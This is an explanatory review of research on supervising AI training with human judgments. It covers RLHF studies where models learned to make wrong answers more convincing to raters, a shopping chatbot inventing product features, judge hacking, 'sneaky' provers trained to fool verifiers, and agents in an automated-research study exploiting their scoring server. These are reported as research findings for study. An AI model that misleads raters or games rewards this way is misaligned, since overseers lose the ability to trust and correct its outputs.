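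Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. This required switching to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and revised the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

That is strong evidence that the missing text mattered, but other changes may have contributed. The revised prompt identified the quotations that matched the story word for word, making it much easier for the reward model to penalize invented ones. In another run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the text. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics take this as a sign that the original pattern was fragile. This is weaker evidence about the human results, because people's miss rate can rise while accuracy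 stays flat, as it did in the original study.

The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did no human study, so they can't tell whether people would miss more of the errors that remained. If the miss rate had risen as much as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%, people would still have accepted fewer wrong answers. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the number would have fallen from about 24 in every 100 answers to about 20. The corrected training could have made the model both more useful and its remaining errors harder to catch.

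### The reply, and what survives

Wen's team replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. People with little time can't read a long article to check every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates their situation. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full texts. They also said they had never instructed, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people, and argued that an exploitable reward doesn't by itself make the resulting deception intentional.

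The reply on intent is reasonable, but the reply on realism is weaker because the paper presents its pipeline as standard and doesn't mention the cuts. The paper's raters also had the story in front of them. Hiding most of the story from the model in training limits what the model can know, so it doesn't imitate a hurried rater, who is limited in what they can check.

The critique gives no reason to doubt that these raters missed more errors after the model's training. The study therefore still shows that optimizing against a flawed stand-in for human judgment can make people miss more errors, even if nobody asks the model to mislead them. But the story questions don't support the broader claim that this emerges from standard RLHF, because a company training a model to answer questions about a document would normally let both that model and the one scoring its answers read the document. The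 increases of about 24 points are therefore poor estimates of what commercial training does.

The programming result is more reliable, but it also has problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that programmers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain most of the effect. A bigger concern is that the reward used only two easy tests, although the researchers had 34 on average. Hurried programmers do test this way, but a company with a full set of tests would probably use them all.

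Both sides accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The critics add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later evidence uses AI models in place of human judges. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of product features. The customer, played by another model, could not see the table and rated the service before finding out whether the product met their needs. As training continued, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did.

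The proposed remedy was to show the judge a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. In an online study with real people, chatbots trained this way led to better choices and higher satisfaction than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. This suggests that the timing of feedback matters, but the study didn't measure how many false claims people noticed.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a close parallel to the original finding. A model trained against an AI judge with no answer key didn't become more accurate, but its errors became more convincing. Adding judges didn't help much. When three judges from different model families all had to approve an answer, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. But the original judge rejected almost all of them when it had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. Answering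 first might also help human raters, but probably only on questions they can answer themselves.

An AI judge can also miss errors that look easy for a person to catch. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The small model that wrote it gained about 5 points of accuracy when the researchers rewarded correctness, but none when they rewarded the judge's approval.

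These results support the mechanism, but they can't show how much more often people would miss errors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives more direct evidence on whether optimizing against a model of human reactions also works on people. It trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's beliefs, and using that model made chatbots more persuasive. But persuasion was the explicit goal, and being persuaded on a political issue isn't the same as missing an error.

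### When nobody rewards persuasion

Solutions can become harder to check even when training rewards only correct answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and based the reward only on the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and solved the same problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

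OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that 75 people judging solutions from different stages of training made nearly twice as many mistakes on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. They had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The problems were simple enough for children, so the raters probably struggled with the presentation rather than the mathematics.

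This can be consistent with Wen's control experiment, in which training on true correctness did much less damage. Kirchner's figure combines missed errors with rejected correct solutions, and confusing text can cause either. In Wen's control, the arguments for answers about stories were generally unconvincing, so raters often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as not accepting the answer. A reward for correctness gives a model no reason to make its errors persuasive or its reasoning clear.

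Kirchner and colleagues tried to fix this by training the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier. Each round has two steps:

- The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

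The sneaky solutions then become training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. In OpenAI's example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution calculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. The later solution's arithmetic is all correct, so a rater has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

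People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover's accuracy had improved about half as much as it does with training on correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a "legibility tax". People also seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

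The choice of reward also seems to matter. The researchers tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary RLHF rewards a model for scoring well with a reward model. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's judgments did not improve significantly in the same pilot.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for their version of Kirchner's method. The rewritten solutions looked shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people caught more errors in them. Both methods also need problems with known answers for training, so they would work on questions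 nobody can yet answer only if the clearer style carried over.

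## How far human judgments can take a model's training

A model trained on people's judgments can sometimes become more accurate than those people, depending on how training uses the judgments. Raters can act as a filter, so that the model trains only on the outputs they accept. They can supply labels, the verdicts or answers the model learns to reproduce. Their judgments can also be one check among several, alongside software tests or AI raters.

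### Raters as a filter

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and raters reject a share f of the right answers (the false alarm rate) and accept a share m of the wrong ones (the miss rate). As shares of all the model's answers, raters accept p(1 − f) that are right and (1 − p)m that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore:

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m]

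With a false alarm rate of 10%, the formula gives these shares:

| Model's accuracy | Miss rate 90% | 70% | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 66% | 97% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.3% | 4% | 48% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% | 100% |

If raters accept 90% of both right and wrong answers, filtering by their judgments doesn't raise the share of right answers. Filtering helps only slightly if they still accept 90% of right answers but only 70% of wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, raters accepted 65% to 70% of the RLHF-trained models' wrong answers to questions about stories.

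The lower rows show why hard tasks require such accurate raters. When a model is right once in a thousand attempts, even a rater who misses only 1% of errors will accept more wrong answers than right ones.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − f)/m, so it helps whenever raters reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, even if they are less accurate than the model. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban were less accurate than the model, but they rejected its wrong answers at about twice the rate of its right ones. As a result, about 80% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 75% of all the model's answers.

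Filtering can also be repeated. Suppose a company trains the model until its answers resemble the accepted ones, then has raters filter the new answers. If the raters miss 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, each round multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5. The model's accuracy rises from 30% to 66% after one round, 90% after two and 97.5% after three, although the raters are never more than 90% accurate.

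This works only if the raters' errors are random, so that if they miss a kind of wrong answer in one round, they will probably catch it in the next. If raters accept the same fifth of the wrong answers and reject the same tenth of the right ones every time, the second round changes nothing and the model stays at 66%. Systematic rater error, rather than the raters' overall accuracy, is therefore the main limit on a filter.

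### Students that surpass their teachers

A model trained on raters' labels learns to predict what the raters would say. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this with a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with them.

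Their measure, the performance gap recovered, compares the three results:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the puzzling case of a student model that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. If training on correct labels would have taken the student to 80%, it has recovered (75 − 70)/(80 − 70), or half, of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and that 80%. A student that only matches its teacher recovers none of the gap.

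A student model can surpass the teacher that labels its training data because the two have different knowledge. For example, a large language model may already represent whether a film review is favourable, so it needs the labels mainly to learn that this is what it should report, and mostly correct labels are enough for that. The teacher's mistakes may also fit no pattern that the student can easily learn, in which case the student reproduces only some of them.

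In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest students typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks, but usually only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. This weakest result is the most relevant to RLHF, because reward models perform the same task.

Burns and colleagues often improved on this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, followed up with tests of this and other methods on other models, and only this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

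### Students that copy their teachers' errors

With unlimited data, a student trained only to fit its teacher's labels will reproduce the teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen when the student was much stronger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but nobody can identify that moment without correct labels. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from a mathematical analysis that training too hard on weak labels makes the student rely on them too much.

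Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including when people are wrong. Before the experiment, the students had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, much of it by people who could do these tasks well. A model learning something that no person can do wouldn't have that advantage.

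A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a student will learn from its labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simplified student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student does better when the teachers' largest errors are of a kind it can't represent and so can't learn. They also show that unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal which teachers to rely on, though a small number of correct labels can.

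This suggests that a company could have expensive specialists label only a small sample, then use that sample to find out which of its ordinary raters' errors the model is learning.

Training can also skip a weaker supervisor's labels on questions the stronger model can already answer. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions those were, and used the stronger model's own answers as labels for them. This method beat the ones they compared it with on three benchmarks.

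The highest recovery so far comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a chat task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, two tasks they had not worked on. However, it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

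The agents could submit each idea to a server and receive a score. Computing that score requires the correct answers. Some agents exploited this set-up. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer without using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries. Because the scores depended on correct answers, the 97% shows how well weak labels can work when researchers can use those answers to search for a method. It is weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has the answers.

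### When a model's own labels beat people's

Most of these experiments use no human labels. An important exception is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which compared labels from people with labels that a model produced for itself.

Their method searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It starts with a few examples labelled at random, often eight. It then picks another example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being labelled true. It keeps the new label if the whole set has become easier for the model to predict. Otherwise it usually discards the label, and does so more often as the search goes on.

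In one test, five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written, and they got 60% right. A model using its own labels got 80%, the same as with correct labels. So people's accuracy didn't limit the model's, but the model surpassed them by using its own labels rather than theirs. The labels they provided as examples for the model were only 53.8% correct, close to guessing.

A second test used real preference data, in which one person had compared each pair of chatbot answers. A model trained on its own labels did substantially better than one trained on the human labels. The researchers scored both models against the majority vote of four people, so training on its own labels brought the model closer to a consensus than training on individual raters' labels did. If most people share a mistake, though, this test counts it as correct.

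Wen and Ankner's team also trained two assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on self-generated labels and the other using one trained on Anthropic's human labels. Another reward model scored the two assistants about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Because a reward model gave these scores, the comparison can't show which assistant made more of the errors that people miss.

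The method fails when the model has no information about what people want. The researchers invented a rule that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests this is because the supervision in such methods comes from the model's earlier training on text. Labels that are consistent with each other can bring out something the model learned in that training, but they can't teach it a preference it never encountered.

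### Helping raters find errors

A model can also help raters by pointing out possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. People wrote some of the summaries to be misleading, with a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight AI-written criticisms.

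The help also led to more invalid criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of unassisted raters' criticisms valid and 71% of assisted raters', but assisted raters made many more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

If raters reject a summary whenever they find the planted flaw, assistance lowers their miss rate from 73% to 55%. By the filter formula, if unaided raters also reject 10% of flawless summaries, the summaries accepted with assistance would be better unless assisted raters rejected more than about 32% of flawless ones. The study didn't measure how often raters rejected flawless summaries. On summaries written by the model, assisted raters reported a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unaided raters, but nobody had established which of those summaries were flawed.

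OpenAI later applied the same idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained to write criticisms. Contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then rated the criticisms, partly by whether they mentioned the planted bug. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, taking a median of about 50 minutes per example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to the short time they spent on each review. They rank gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, second and the difficulty of the bugs third.

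CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Contractors who edited its criticism wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They didn't find more real problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but their reviews contained fewer nonexistent bugs because they removed some of its false alarms.

### Combining people with an AI rater

People can add information even when an AI rater is more accurate than they are, as long as the two make different mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The researchers built an AI rater that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed.

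| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, unaided people otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, people shown evidence otherwise | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Combining the ratings was more accurate than using either people or the AI alone. The improvement was small because people judged only 15% of the sentences. They were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on those, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

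They also varied what the AI showed people on the 280 uncertain sentences. Showing search results together with quotations from web pages helped significantly. When the AI's verdict was right, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

When people were also shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, they relied on it too much. People shown everything except the AI's confidence were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people opposing arguments for each verdict neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some people ignored the long text.

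This explanation for why help sometimes fails seems sensible, because people can judge a quotation for themselves but may defer to a verdict. Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't clearly support it, since people who saw the AI's suggested answers did no worse when the AI was wrong. But they saw two suggestions for each question, which may have made them less likely to defer to either one.

Some of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because many of the people who saw evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided group was new to the task. In a final round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company may gain more from training its raters than from giving them an assistant.

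### When a program can check the answer

If a program can establish that an answer is correct, training doesn't need a rater's verdict. A perfect checker has a miss rate of zero (the last column of the filter table), so every answer it accepts is right and safe to train on, however rarely the model succeeds. At a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs an average of 1,000 attempts to find a right answer. The model's improvement then depends on whether it ever finds a right answer and how many attempts the company can pay for.

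Proof checkers such as Lean come close to this ideal once someone has stated the theorem correctly. Checking against known final answers also works well in mathematics, although a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Software tests are less reliable because they check only the cases they contain. If problems are so hard that a model solves only 1% of them, and the tests pass 1% of its wrong programs, about half of the programs that pass will be wrong.

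An AI judge doesn't remove the limit in the same way, because it makes mistakes too. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on written proofs of Olympiad-level problems that experts had graded. With correct and flawed proofs weighted equally, the models' accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes a judge filled in a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof, much as the experienced mathematicians in the CheckMate study mentally corrected misstated theorems.

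Naik and colleagues combined 12 judgments of each proof, made under different instructions, and accepted the proof if at least eight were favourable. One helpful instruction was to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Combining the judgments raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1 points. The method still depended on human judgment, because they needed the experts' grades to develop it. They also note that programs still struggle to translate ordinary written proofs into a form a proof checker can read.

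People are still needed wherever nobody can write down what counts as correct. For example, readers' needs partly determine whether a summary leaves out something important, a reply to a patient is appropriate, or an explanation is clear. When a question is about people's preferences, their considered judgment is the ground truth. Even with automatic checks, somebody has to decide whether the tests or the formal statement capture what the user wanted. Anthropic notes that most problems in making AI systems behave as intended have no single objective measure of success.

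### Is the ceiling near?

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues wrote that models had passed the point where typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help. An experiment in the appendix of the same paper is the best evidence that help may not be enough. The researchers generated many solutions to hard competition programming problems, then paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and criticisms from an early critic model made no significant difference.

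The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it had only one attempt at each criticism, while finding the solutions had taken many attempts. Contractors who could run the code might also have done better. The experiment shows that raters can reach a limit where a weak assistant doesn't help, but a better critic or better tools might raise that limit.

Saunders and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that human judgments can take training further as models improve. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved even faster. If that continued, the help models give raters would keep pace with the difficulty of judging their outputs. However, the models still seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out, and this gap showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. These models are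 long obsolete, and the pattern was less clear on the artificial tasks the researchers also tried.

Jain and colleagues' result is more recent and involves real chatbot answers, which makes it stronger evidence that people can still contribute alongside a more accurate AI. But a quotation to check a fact against is about the easiest kind of help to use. A rater who can't follow a proof often can't judge a criticism of it either. Assistants can therefore probably extend training on human judgments furthest on tasks where they can reduce a hard judgment to something the rater can check directly, such as a quotation or a line of code that fails on a particular input.

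None of these studies trained a model on assisted raters' judgments to see whether it became more accurate. McAleese and colleagues call that the ideal test but found it too expensive, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels. Even a large gain in detection might not make up for those biases. Suppose a model starts at 30% accuracy and raters reject 10% of right answers. Unaided, they miss a random 30% of the errors in each round. With an assistant they miss only 10%, but they accept the same wrong answers and reject the same right ones every time. After one round of filtering and retraining, the model is at 56% without the assistant and 79% with it. After two rounds both are at 79%, and after three the model is at 92% without the assistant and still at 79% with it.
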